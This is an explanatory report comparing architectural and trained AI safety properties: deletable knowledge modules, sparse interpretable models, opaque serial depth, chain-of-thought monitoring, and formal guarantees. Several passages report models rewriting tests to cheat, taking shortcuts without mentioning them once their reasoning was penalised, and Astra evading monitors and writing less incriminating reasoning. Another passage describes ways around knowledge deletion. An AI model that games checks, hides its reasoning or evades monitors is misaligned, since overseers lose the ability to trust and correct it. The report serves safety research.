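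Cheating may also be harder to isolate than virology. Virology papers have their own vocabulary, while a model that rewrites a test uses much the same programming skills as one that writes an honest solution. If GRAFT stores useful skills in the wrong set, removing the cheating removes them too. GRAFT often did worse on the intended task than a simple penalty did. It can also fail completely if the model starts to cheat on every attempt, because it has no honest work to learn from.

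### What deletion guarantees

Deleting a module is an enforced property because a module without weights contributes nothing, whatever those weights were, and no prompt can bring it back. The removal of virology knowledge from the whole model is not enforced, since it depends on how well the labels covered the subject and on what the shared weights learned from the rest of the training data. GRAM and REX are therefore structural aids to a trained property, by the definitions used for ASIDE's rotated embeddings.

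Even perfect routing would leave two ways around the deletion. An attacker with the weights can retrain the model on the subject, just as they can when the training data was filtered. Someone without the weights can paste a dangerous paper into the prompt and ask for help with it. Shilov and colleagues expect their method to be vulnerable to this second attack.

A company that runs the model on its own computers is in a stronger position. It can control who fine-tunes the model, and it can use ordinary software outside the model to switch on the virology module only for approved users. But the module still exists, so an outsider with a stolen password could gain access to it, and anyone who stole the full set of weights would also have the virology knowledge.

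## Can a model's reasoning be made readable by design?

Removing a model's knowledge of virology doesn't show how the model uses the knowledge it keeps. If people could follow its reasoning, they could look for harmful plans directly. Some researchers have tried to restructure models internally so that people can understand their calculations. Developers also rely on the chain of thought, the text that current models write before they answer. The architecture of an ordinary transformer forces long calculations to pass through that text, but it can't ensure that the text describes the model's reasoning accurately.

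### Deleting most of the connections

An ordinary model is hard to read because each neuron, a small unit that adds up its inputs and passes on the result, responds to many unrelated things, and each idea is spread over many neurons. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to prevent this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* by removing most of the connections, which leaves each neuron little room to mix ideas. After every training step, they keep the largest weights, or connection strengths, in each part of the model and set the rest to zero. They tighten the limit gradually until, in the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is left.

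Gao and colleagues trained these models on Python code and gave them 20 small tasks, each with two possible answers. They measured readability by the size of each task's circuit, the smallest set of connections that can do the task alone. They found each circuit with a program that froze as many neurons as possible at their average values while the rest still gave the right answer a probability of about 86%. The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

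One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. When the quoted text is about to end, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value, which determines the closing mark.

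Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "opening bracket" signal over all the text so far, and uses a high average as a sign that one list is inside another. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model write one bracket where it needed two. The model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a mistake is better evidence that the researchers understood the model than finding a small circuit is.

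Each of the three circuits that Gao and colleagues studied closely took about a day of a researcher's time. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. At that rate, a sparse equivalent of a model that cost $100 million to train would cost at least $10 billion. Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models ever to match the leading ones, and they had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

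A sparse model might still help people study an ordinary one. In an early experiment, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary model, with a translator between the two at each layer. When they flipped the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to choose the other mark. They suggest doing the same for a narrow behaviour such as deception, which would take far less work than explaining a whole model.

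A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found explanations for a substantial fraction of the individual nonzero weights in sparse models, but could not do the same for ordinary models. Like the earlier work, it used small models, so it doesn't show whether the result holds for larger ones.

The program enforces sparsity by deleting all but a small number of connections, even those that training would otherwise keep. This sparsity helps make the model readable but does not guarantee it, because some neurons still take part in several unrelated tasks, especially in the more complicated circuits.

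### Naming the concepts behind each word

A concept bottleneck is a layer whose numbers stand for concepts that people have named, such as "infectious disease". The model makes its predictions from those numbers. *Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design* (2024) used over 700 concepts in protein models with up to 3 billion weights, and *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) applied the method to ordinary text.

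Steerling-8B, with 8 billion weights, appears to be the largest such model for text. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues built it at Guide Labs and describe it in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026). To produce training text labelled with concepts, their software tagged millions of documents, merged hundreds of millions of tags into about 33,000 concepts, and then labelled more than a trillion tokens. Steerling learned to predict the labels as well as the text.

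Steerling's concept layer sits between the transformer and the final step, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. Each score is a sum of contributions. For example, the word "fever" might score 5.0, with 3.2 from "infectious disease", 1.1 from "symptoms" and 0.7 from unnamed parts of the layer. An operator who wanted the model to avoid the subject could set the first contribution to zero without retraining the model, and the score would drop to 1.8.

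The unnamed part is included because no list of concepts covers everything, but *Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design* warns that a model may come to depend on it and ignore the named concepts. In Steerling's case, Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without the concept layer over a thousandfold range of computation. Encouragingly, larger models passed more of each prediction through the concepts, and other measures of readability also improved. The layer made the models slightly worse, but the gap did not grow with scale.

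Steerling-8B itself scored within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. Those models also learned from different data, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the concepts. The comparison between matched models isolates it better, and suggests a penalty far smaller than that of sparse weights.

However, a concept layer reveals less than a sparse circuit. The sum is exact whatever the weights are, but training determines whether the number labelled "infectious disease" tracks infectious disease. The layer also comes after most of the transformer's computation. It can show that "medicine" and "politeness" made a certain word more likely, but not the steps that led to the model's output.

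### Why long calculations must pass through text

A transformer's calculations move up through its layers. Each layer can use the numbers computed for earlier tokens, but only those from the layer below, and the causal mask rules out later tokens. A chain of calculation can therefore pass through no more layers than the model has, however long the text is. At the top, the model picks a token, and only this token returns to the bottom layer, where the next chain can begin.

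Suppose a task is to scramble a number 1,000 times by a fixed rule, starting each time from the last result, as some password systems do. With a good rule, nobody knows a way to skip ahead. If a model needs five layers for each scramble and has 60 layers, it can do 12 scrambles before it must write something down, so it must pass information through its text at least 83 times to finish the task.

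*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) quantifies this argument with opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of simple operations between one readable point and the next. Operations that can run in parallel count as one step. For example, adding eight numbers takes three steps, because the first step can add four pairs, the second two pairs and the third the last pair. A million such sums run in parallel also take three steps.

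For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, they calculated that the depth is at most

11,322 + 20 × log2(T),

where T is the number of tokens in the text. At the model's maximum of 131,072 tokens, or 2^17, this comes to 11,662. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 steps. If the model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning, it can carry out up to about 11.7 million steps in sequence, but never more than 11,662 of them without passing through a token. That is an enforced property, and it would hold even if training had given the model every reason to keep its reasoning to itself.

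Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a similar measure at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. For a standard transformer with L layers, lists of d numbers for each token and a text of S tokens, they give the approximation

depth ≈ L × (4 log2(d) + log2(S) + 17).

A model with 60 layers, lists of 8,192 numbers and 131,072 tokens has a depth of 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. Doubling the number of layers doubles the depth, but doubling the length of the lists adds only 240. Developers can therefore make a model much larger without making its hidden chains much longer. None of the open models that write their reasoning has a depth above 17,000 by this measure, and depth has grown slowly in recent years.

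The limit matters most for tasks that need a long chain of steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of planning under uncertainty, which shallow calculations probably can't solve in general. So a complicated scheme is more likely to leave traces in the text than a quick decision, which may fit easily into several thousand steps.

### Designs that skip the words

In latent reasoning, the model feeds the numbers from its top layer back into its bottom layer without first turning them into a word. Coconut, which Meta researchers introduced in 2024, works this way. The method is attractive because these numbers can carry far more information than a word. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 150,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while a list of 4,000 numbers with 16 bits each can hold 64,000. *Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026) describes a model that sends such a list from each token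 to the next as it writes, without extra passes through its layers for each token. The text such a model produces may look normal, but the model can do a long calculation without writing out the steps.

A looped transformer feeds the output of a block of layers back into the same block several times before the model picks the next token. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that can repeat its block any number of times, so it can do more computation on a hard problem without writing more. Unlike methods based on a chain of thought, it needs no special training data. Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...* that some studies have found looped models match standard ones with 50 to 90% less computing power.

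The table below compares the designs. The figure for latent reasoning is for a hypothetical version of Gemma 3 27B that takes 1,000 such steps.

| Design | What returns to lower layers | Longest chain without text |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | A written token | One pass through the model: 11,662 steps for Gemma 3 27B |
| Looped transformer | A block's internal numbers | Grows with the number of loops |
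| Latent reasoning | The top layer's internal numbers | Grows with the number of hidden steps: about 11.7 million for 1,000 |

For some designs, the depth depends on what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma, another Google model, drafts many tokens at once and revises them over several rounds. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts its depth at 28.6 times that of the corresponding ordinary model if people can't read what passes between rounds, and at 1.1 times if they can.

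Sheffield and colleagues therefore set rules for what counts as readable. The model must have learned the tokens by imitating human text or similar material, such as code. Its developer must not add new symbols for it to think in, or train it to treat the existing ones as a code for its internal numbers. Anyone who knows the architecture and the training plan can apply these rules before training starts, so a company could use them to decide what to build. The drawback is that a chain of thought still counts as readable even if ordinary training later turns it into gibberish.

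### The dispute over Astra

In September 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI had used looping in part of GPT-6 Astra, then its newest model. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if this was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Several experts told Kahn that they worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

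OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of its leading models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of that of the 2023 model GPT-4. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, points out that looping adds calculation before the next token, just as extra layers do, and doesn't by itself suppress written reasoning. A model that runs 60 layers twice has about the same depth as one with 120 layers. Looping is a concern mainly because developers can easily increase the number of loops. Sheffield and colleagues write that even doubling the depth would equal years of growth at the usual pace. They think Astra might be two or three times as deep as OpenAI's previous models, some of which may have been shallower than GPT-4.

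Astra can certainly do a lot without writing out its reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measured how long tasks can take a person before the model, with no written reasoning, succeeds on only half of them. The answer was probably 15 to 40 minutes, but the estimate is rough because Astra did so well on the tests. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had expected models to pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

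OpenAI also found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. One of its researchers, Tomek Korbak, attributed this to greater intelligence rather than changes in architecture. Sheffield and colleagues think a deeper architecture could have contributed significantly. Outsiders can't settle the question without knowing the design. But if Pachocki's figure is right, the jump in what the model can do without writing out its reasoning shows that depth poorly predicts how much a model achieves within its limit. A thousandfold increase from latent reasoning would still be very different from a twofold one.

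Pachocki's figure also rules out long chains of latent reasoning in Astra, but it describes OpenAI's current models and is not a promise about later ones. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI promised in Astra's safety report not to accept further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit", which the report doesn't define. Adler's red line also seems to have been more of a shared understanding than a rule. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard with technical specifications. Such a standard could sensibly limit depth, because a company could state its model's depth as a multiple of a known model's without publishing the design.

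### Why readable reasoning may not be honest

In the scrambling example, the model has to record its progress in the text somehow, but it does not have to record why it is doing the task or whether it intends to cheat. Deciding to cheat takes few steps, so the model can do that without writing anything.

Dragan and Popa (2026) report in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that Google accidentally penalised a model's written reasoning for shortcuts during training. Shortcuts that the model discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them more than tripled, from 11.2% to 36.4%. A developer who looked only at the reasoning would have seen a great improvement while missing more than a third of the shortcuts. The penalty changed only the model's weights, so it did not affect the limit on how much the model could calculate without writing it down.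 Google gives the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

Anthropic has made similar mistakes. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's chains of thought to the program that assigns rewards. The error also affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time. The models could have learned from this to leave things out of their chains of thought, though the exposure doesn't prove that they did.

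OpenAI has tried since its first reasoning model to avoid supervising the chain of thought, so that training gives a model no direct incentive to hide anything there. But Pachocki (2026) writes in *An Alien Mind* that the company's ability to rely on monitoring is "progressively diminishing". Models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing out any reasoning. Their reasoning is also increasingly mixed with messages to people and other AI systems, which developers have to supervise.

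OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write incriminating things in its reasoning, and that it sometimes evaded the monitors when testers told it to try. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. This drop is good news if the flags were based on what the model did, but it is harder to interpret to the extent that they were based on what it wrote, because a model that mentions less will also receive fewer flags.

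Ordinary software can solve part of this problem by deleting the chain of thought before an answer reaches the program that assigns rewards. This would be outside enforcement of the kind that keeps a stranger's email away from an agent's planner. The accidents at Google and Anthropic show that this software needs testing like any other security boundary. It also needs a clear line between reasoning and communication, which Pachocki says is becoming harder to draw. The software removes one incentive for a model to conceal things, but it doesn't teach the model to write down its real reasons.

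## Does built-in structure cost performance as models grow?

Sparse models are easier to interpret, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones. If every built-in property required that much extra computation, developers of large models could hardly use any. The best evidence on how much computation built-in properties require comes from symmetry, because researchers can either build it into a model or let the model learn it, and then compare the results. Built-in symmetry has often made models more accurate for the same amount of computation, yet some of the most successful recent models don't use it.

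### Two ways to get a symmetry

If someone turns a molecule, the forces on its atoms turn with it. A model f is equivariant if its outputs follow its inputs in this way:

f(gx) = g f(x)

Here x is the input and g is a transformation, such as a rotation. Rotating the molecule and then running the model must give the same answer as running the model and then rotating its output.

Suppose one layer of a model takes a position (u, v) and calculates a force from it. An ordinary layer has four weights and outputs (au + bv, cu + dv). A quarter turn changes (u, v) to (−v, u), and the equation above then holds only if d = a and c = −b. A designer can build this in by giving the layer just two weights:

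(au + bv, −bu + av)

With a = 3 and b = 1, the position (2, 0) gives the force (6, −2). Rotating the position a quarter turn to (0, 2) also rotates the force a quarter turn, to (2, 6). This holds for any a and b, so the symmetry is an enforced property.

The alternative is data augmentation, or training an ordinary model on rotated copies of the data. Training then pushes d towards a and c towards −b, but nothing makes them exactly equal. How many copies the model needs depends on the symmetry. *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* (Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues, 2026) gives rough estimates for models that predict the forces between atoms. The estimates assume that shifts below 0.1 ångström, a small fraction of an atom's width, make little difference.

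| Symmetry | Copies of each example needed |
|---|---|
| Mirror images | 2 |
| Rotations | About 20,000 |
| Shifts in position | About 1 million in a small repeating crystal, otherwise unlimited |
| Reordering 30 neighbouring atoms | 30!, or about 3 × 10^32 |

Nearly all current models of this kind build in the last two symmetries, and the debate is mainly about rotations. Tasks that require less precision need fewer copies. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a small transformer learned to recognise rotated objects from a modest number of copies, but it struggled with transformations that distort angles.

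An ordinary model can also gain exact symmetry after training. For quarter turns, a program runs the model on all four rotations of the input, turns the four answers back and averages them. The average is equivariant whatever the model's weights are, but it requires four runs instead of one. In *Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate* (2026), a model trained with augmentation alone missed an accuracy target that an equivariant model reached, and adding this averaging closed the gap. For rotations by any angle, a program can average over only a sample of the angles, so a small error may remain.

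### What the scaling studies found

In *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (2024), Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues trained an ordinary transformer and an equivariant one to predict how rigid objects move and collide. When both were trained with the same amount of computation, from 10^16 to 10^19 arithmetic operations, the equivariant model's error was always about half the ordinary model's. The ordinary model's error was proportional to computation raised to the power −0.268, so halving it would take about 13 times as much computation (2^(1/0.268)).

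Much of the equivariant model's advantage could disappear on real hardware. AI chips are fastest at large, uniform multiplications, but the equivariant model used many small operations that left the chips partly idle. Two models with the same number of operations could differ tenfold in training time, though better software might narrow the difference. With little data, the ordinary model also caught up in accuracy after thousands of training passes over rotated copies. The largest training run used about a millionth of the computation used for the biggest language models in 2024, so the study doesn't show what happens at that scale.

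Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found that built-in structure gives an advantage that grows with scale. They trained four types of model to predict energies and forces in molecules, and measured how quickly the error fell.

| Model | Exponent | Error remaining after a tenfold increase in computation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.142 | 72% |
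| EGNN (equivariant) | 0.173 | 67% |
| GemNet-OC (equivariant) | 0.255 | 56% |
| eSEN (equivariant) | 0.403 | 40% |

The pattern was similar when compute was measured in hours on identical chips instead of operations. Penalising the ordinary model for breaking the symmetry did not improve its exponent.

All three equivariant models respect rotations, however, so symmetry alone can't explain why eSEN's exponent is more than twice EGNN's. GemNet-OC and eSEN also represent the arrangement of atoms in more detail, which probably explains much of the gain. The ordinary model was basic, and every model had to fit on a single chip.

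A stronger ordinary model, trained by Bigi, Pegolo and their co-authors, did much better. It had 730 million weights and had to learn rotations from data. On a test of finding stable materials, it scored 0.924, against 0.925 for a version of eSEN. A separate model of the same design, with 190 million weights and trained on molecules, had lower energy errors than eSEN in all seven categories of a molecular test and lower force errors in five. Both models needed more passes through the data, but each pass took less compute. Bigi and colleagues say further tuning could change the comparison in either direction. Together, these studies show that built-in symmetry need not hurt performance as models grow, but they don't show that large models need it.

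### AlphaFold and image recognition

AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, was the best-known success of built-in symmetry. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes how the program's final stage gives each building block of a protein its own position and orientation. Attention compares points relative to those blocks, so rotating the whole protein doesn't change the comparison. In a blind contest, AlphaFold 2's median error was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method.

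AlphaFold 3 dropped this design. Besides proteins, it had to handle DNA, drugs and other molecules, and a scheme based on the building blocks of proteins fitted them poorly. It works directly on the coordinates of atoms instead. Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) report in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* that it didn't need built-in symmetry for rotations or shifts, so they left it out to simplify the model. AlphaFold 3 was more accurate than its predecessor even on proteins, but so much else had changed that the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing the symmetry.

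AlphaFold 3 also predicts some structures that real molecules can't have. In one test, 4.4% of its predictions broke the rules of handedness, for example by giving part of a molecule the mirror image of its true form. It sometimes put two atoms in the same place. Removing the rotational symmetry doesn't obviously explain the handedness errors, since a model can treat every rotation of a molecule consistently and still predict its mirror image. AlphaFold 2 learned handedness mainly from the way its errors were scored in training. A separate physics program then adjusted its finished predictions to make the bond shapes exact, which is a form of outside enforcement.

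Image recognition followed a similar path. A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image, so if a cat moves to the right, the network's response to it moves too. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, treats them as tokens and has to learn much of this behavior from examples. In 2020, Google researchers found that vision transformers did worse than comparable convolutional networks when both were trained on 1.3 million images, but better when both were trained on 300 million. But in 2023, a Google DeepMind team trained convolutional networks on about 4 billion images and matched vision transformers trained with similar amounts of computation.

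### The bitter lesson and its limits

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) makes the standard argument against building in structure. It concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods that use more computation are the most effective in the end, "and by a large margin". Researchers who treat the available computation as fixed build in their own knowledge, which gives better results at first. But computation keeps getting cheaper, and general methods such as search and learning make better use of it. Chess and Go programs that relied on human strategy lost to programs that relied on search and learning. Sutton named convolution as one of the few built-in ideas that modern vision systems still used, and a year later vision transformers did without most of it.

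The AlphaFold and image results fit this argument fairly well, and the scaling studies of symmetry less well. All of them mainly measure average performance, but a safety property may have to hold in the worst case. A model can improve on average without getting closer to a worst-case guarantee.

*The dark side of the forces* (Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti, 2024) compares two ways for a model to predict the forces on atoms. The model can calculate the energy of a group of atoms and derive the forces from how that energy changes as the atoms move. Those forces conserve energy whatever the weights are. Predicting the forces directly is two to three times faster but gives no such guarantee. In tests on water, the direct model's average force error was only about 30% higher. But in a simulation of water cut off from its surroundings, which should have stayed near its starting temperature, the small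 errors kept adding energy. The water heated up at about 7,000 billion degrees per second, which would add about 700 degrees in a simulation covering just a ten-billionth of a second.

The three researchers acknowledge that larger and more accurate models should drift less. They also found a way to keep most of the guarantee's benefit while running faster. A developer can train a model to predict forces directly, then fine-tune it to derive them from energy. During a simulation, the program uses the directly predicted forces, which are faster to compute, for most steps and the energy-conserving ones at every eighth step. This was about 20% slower than using the direct forces alone, and the results were almost the same as with full conservation.

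*On the Theoretical Limits of Learning Unconstrained Interatomic Potentials* (Ananth and Yue, 2026) shows mathematically that a model with low average error can still behave very wrongly in simulation. The paper constructs a model that is almost perfect wherever the atoms are likely to be, but has a false low-energy region elsewhere. Its average error is tiny because the test data almost never includes that region. A simulation that starts there can stay trapped for a time that grows exponentially with the number of atoms. In a related construction, even a simulation that runs forever ends up almost entirely in the wrong arrangements.

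Ananth and Yue don't claim that any existing model fails this badly. Their result also counts against relying on symmetry, because a guarantee has to cover the failure that matters, and under certain assumptions the second failure can occur even in models with built-in symmetry and energy conservation. That failure is ruled out if the model's energy is nowhere much lower than the true energy. For a language model, the counterpart of the false region would be a rare kind of prompt on which it behaves badly. Ordinary tests might never include such a prompt, but an attacker would look for it.

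### Structures that survived

Some built-in structures have lasted through enormous growth in language models. The clearest case is the causal mask, which stops each token from reading later ones. In a long text of n tokens, it cuts the number of pairs that attention compares from n² to n(n + 1)/2, or about half. It also prevents new tokens from changing the keys and values of earlier ones, so the program can store these and reuse them for each new token. When a model is writing, the mask removes no information the model could have used, because the later tokens don't exist yet.

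Mixture-of-experts layers also save computation, because each token passes through only a few of the experts. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, for example, uses about 3 billion of its 35 billion weights for each token. This limit on weights per token holds whatever values the weights have. Each expert is an ordinary block of large matrix multiplications, which chips handle well, although moving tokens between experts on different chips takes some time.

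### What decides the price

Built-in structure hurts performance if it excludes solutions the model needs or if it runs inefficiently on current chips. When the laws of physics are the same in every direction, building in rotational symmetry rules out only wrong answers, so its main drawback is the complicated operations needed to enforce it. AlphaFold 2's design was specific to proteins, which became a problem when AlphaFold 3 had to represent other molecules that didn't fit that design.

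Proposed safety structures also differ in how much they limit what a model can calculate and how efficiently they run on chips. Removable knowledge modules are ordinary blocks beside the core of the model, which helps explain why GRAM lost only a few percent of its general performance by its paper's own measure. Sparse weights do badly in both respects. They limit what a model of a given size can calculate, and chips gain little speed from skipping scattered multiplications. Chips designed for sparse models would reduce only the speed problem.

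A hard mask on untrusted text would run about as efficiently as a causal mask, but it would prevent the model from doing tasks that require reading that text, such as summarising an email. Information-flow control has a similar problem when it hides text that an agent needs for its next decision. In one system, its label checks cut the number of completed tasks by nearly half. Better planning, unlike faster chips, can recover some of those tasks.

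## Which safety properties have to be trained, and how reliable is that?

The causal mask, an agent's tool limits and a removable knowledge module act respectively on a token's position, a tool's name and a block of weights. A program can identify all of these without understanding them, so guarantees about them can hold however training turns out. Honesty and care for a user's interests depend instead on what the model's words mean and what it is trying to do. Nobody has found a way to build these properties into the architecture, so they have to be trained, and the results vary enormously from one model to another.

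### Guarantees about the form of an answer

Developers can guarantee the form of a language model's output by writing a grammar, a set of rules for which texts are allowed. Before the model picks each token, the software running it gives every token that would break the rules a score of minus infinity, as the causal mask does for later tokens. If the reply must be a date and the model has written "2026-1", the next character can only be 0, 1 or 2. The reply will follow the grammar whatever the weights are, unless a length limit cuts it off.

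Suppose an engineer's program asks a model whether a bridge is safe and accepts only "yes" or "no".

| | yes | no | unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Probability without the grammar | 24% | 9% | 67% |
| Probability with the grammar | 73% | 27% | 0% |

The grammar guarantees the engineer a usable reply. Without it, the model would most likely have output "I don't know", but the grammar forces it to output that the bridge is probably fine. Adding "unknown" to the allowed answers would fix that, though no grammar can ensure that the answer is true.

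### Keeping a robot within limits

A robot's action is usually a list of numbers, such as speeds, so a designer can define the allowed actions as a set C. A projection layer at the end of the model replaces the proposed action a with the closest allowed one:

safe action = the b in C for which ‖b − a‖² is smallest.

In one dimension, if C runs from a lower limit l to an upper limit u, this is just min(max(a, l), u).

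Suppose a model controls a cart on a rail, one metre from a wall, and the brakes can reduce its speed by 2 metres per second every second. At speed v the cart needs v²/4 metres to stop, so it can safely approach the wall at up to √(4 × 1) = 2 metres per second. If the model outputs a speed of 5 metres per second, the layer reduces it to 2, but it leaves a speed of 1.2 unchanged. The limit falls to 1 metre per second when the cart is 25 centimetres from the wall. As long as the layer recalculates the limit often and leaves a small margin for the delay between checks, the cart will not hit the wall, whatever the model's weights are.

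The guarantee assumes that the sensor measures the distance correctly and that the brakes work as well on a wet rail as on a dry one. The problem is harder if the robot must avoid people instead of a wall, because the layer then needs their positions, which usually come from a trained vision model. If the model gets those positions wrong, the layer may still project every action perfectly, but onto the wrong set.

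### Why nobody can write down the set of honest answers

To do the same for honesty, a designer would need the set of honest answers. "The bridge is safe" belongs in that set only if the model believes it. A rule based only on the text therefore can't distinguish honest answers from lies, because one model may believe the sentence while another doesn't.

The rule would also have to read the model's beliefs, and the architecture doesn't fix where those are represented. Suppose the 17th neuron in some layer of a model is active when the model takes a statement to be true. Swapping that neuron with the 18th, along with all their connections, leaves every output the same, but a rule that reads the 17th neuron now reads something else. So a rule tied to a fixed place can't work for every setting of the weights. Steerling keeps named concepts in fixed places, but only training makes the names accurate.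 Researchers can also look for signs of belief in a trained model, but their findings apply to those weights and the examples they tried.

Reading a model's beliefs would still not be enough to prevent it from misleading people with true statements. For example, "No inspector has found a crack" is true of a bridge that no inspector has visited, but it misleads anyone who doesn't know the bridge was never inspected. Care for a user's interests is even harder to define, because the same advice to take out a loan can help one person and ruin another. Information-flow labels also can't record what an agent's planner intends.

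Claims that a program can check are an exception. If a model must attach a formal proof to each mathematical answer, ordinary software can hold back any answer whose proof fails, regardless of the model's beliefs. Some researchers hope to extend this kind of checking to many more kinds of claims.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) proposes using three components to give formal guarantees about what an AI system does to the world. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the system meets the specification, or an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't, assuming the world model is right.

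Suppose an AI system operates the gates of a reservoir, and the specification is that the water must stay below 10 metres. According to the world model, rivers add at most 0.5 metres an hour, and fully open gates remove 0.8. The system checks the level every hour. Below 9 metres, the AI may set the gates to any position, but at 9 metres or above, ordinary software opens them fully. In the worst case, the water is just under 9 metres with the gates closed, and it rises to just under 9.5 by the next check. After that it falls by at least 0.3 metres an hour. If the water starts below 9.5 metres, it can never reach 10.

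This approach is attractive because nobody has to trust the AI system or understand its weights. The proof would hold even if the system were trying to flood the valley. The system could also write the proof itself, because a small program can check a proof regardless of who wrote it. The world model needs only the detail that the specification requires, and where its builders are unsure, they can assume the worst, as they do for the rivers in the reservoir example.

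But the guarantee depends on the world model being accurate. If a storm brought 1.5 metres of water in an hour, the level could rise from 8.9 metres to 10.4, and the proof would still be valid. Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification. Hydrologists can attempt that for a reservoir, but a world model for an assistant that talks to millions of people would have to predict how those people react. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes this work among its priorities but notes that such world models "remain challenging to construct".

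The specification has the same problem. "The assistant doesn't deceive its users" can't be written as a formula the way "the water stays below 10 metres" can. In a passage about turning what a model has learned into verified code, the Singapore document gives the example of a physicist who could write a program for steering a rocket, but not one for how they recognise their mother.

The approach arguably doesn't have to cover everything. Using the most powerful systems only for work with clear specifications, such as designing chips or running power grids, would already be worth a lot. But it would not make assistants honest, and they are the AI systems most people use.

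### Bengio's Scientist AI

AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio wants to remove a model's incentives to lie instead of restricting what it can say. LawZero, the nonprofit where he is scientific director, is developing a system called Scientist AI. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* argues that developers train assistants to please people, which teaches the models to choose answers for their effects and leads to flattery and unintended goals. The central part of Scientist AI, the Predictor, only estimates how likely a statement is to be true, with no aim of pleasing people.

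*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) relies on two features of the Predictor's training. The first is that software rewrites most of the training texts as records of who said what, so "The bridge is safe" becomes "The construction company stated in May that the bridge is safe". The Predictor has to explain why the company said so. The bridge may be safe, or the company may want to be paid. When someone asks whether the bridge is safe, the Predictor should then give its own estimate rather than imitate the company.

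The other feature is consequence invariance. Training uses a fixed set of data and never rewards a prediction for what happens after people act on it, so a Predictor would gain nothing during training by manipulating its users.

The Predictor can also check an agent's actions, though *AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining it with independent verification and operational controls. The paper gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. Suppose the Predictor puts the chance of a serious failure at 1% with the patch and 0.1% without it. Installing the patch would multiply the odds of harm by about ten, so ordinary code would block it if the limit were a factor of five.

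The main result of Bengio and colleagues is a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, one that would cause serious harm even with this check in place:

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

They group all possible Predictors by training error, and R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training favours some over others. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. They argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require the Predictor to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions. They expect C to be small because nothing in the training rewards such a pattern. The bound depends on these arguments rather than on measurements of R and C.

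The argument about R looks the weaker of the two, because a neural network uses the same weights for many answers and its mistakes may not be independent. If harm required 20 mistakes, each with an independent 10% chance, the chance of all 20 would be 10^−20. But one error about how a virus spreads could make the network underestimate the danger in all 20 answers, and the chance might then be close to 10%. Bengio and colleagues can reply that such mistakes raise the training error, so more training should remove them. That helps less if the dangerous questions are rare, because rare questions contribute little to the training error. Ananth and Yue's molecular models had the same weakness.

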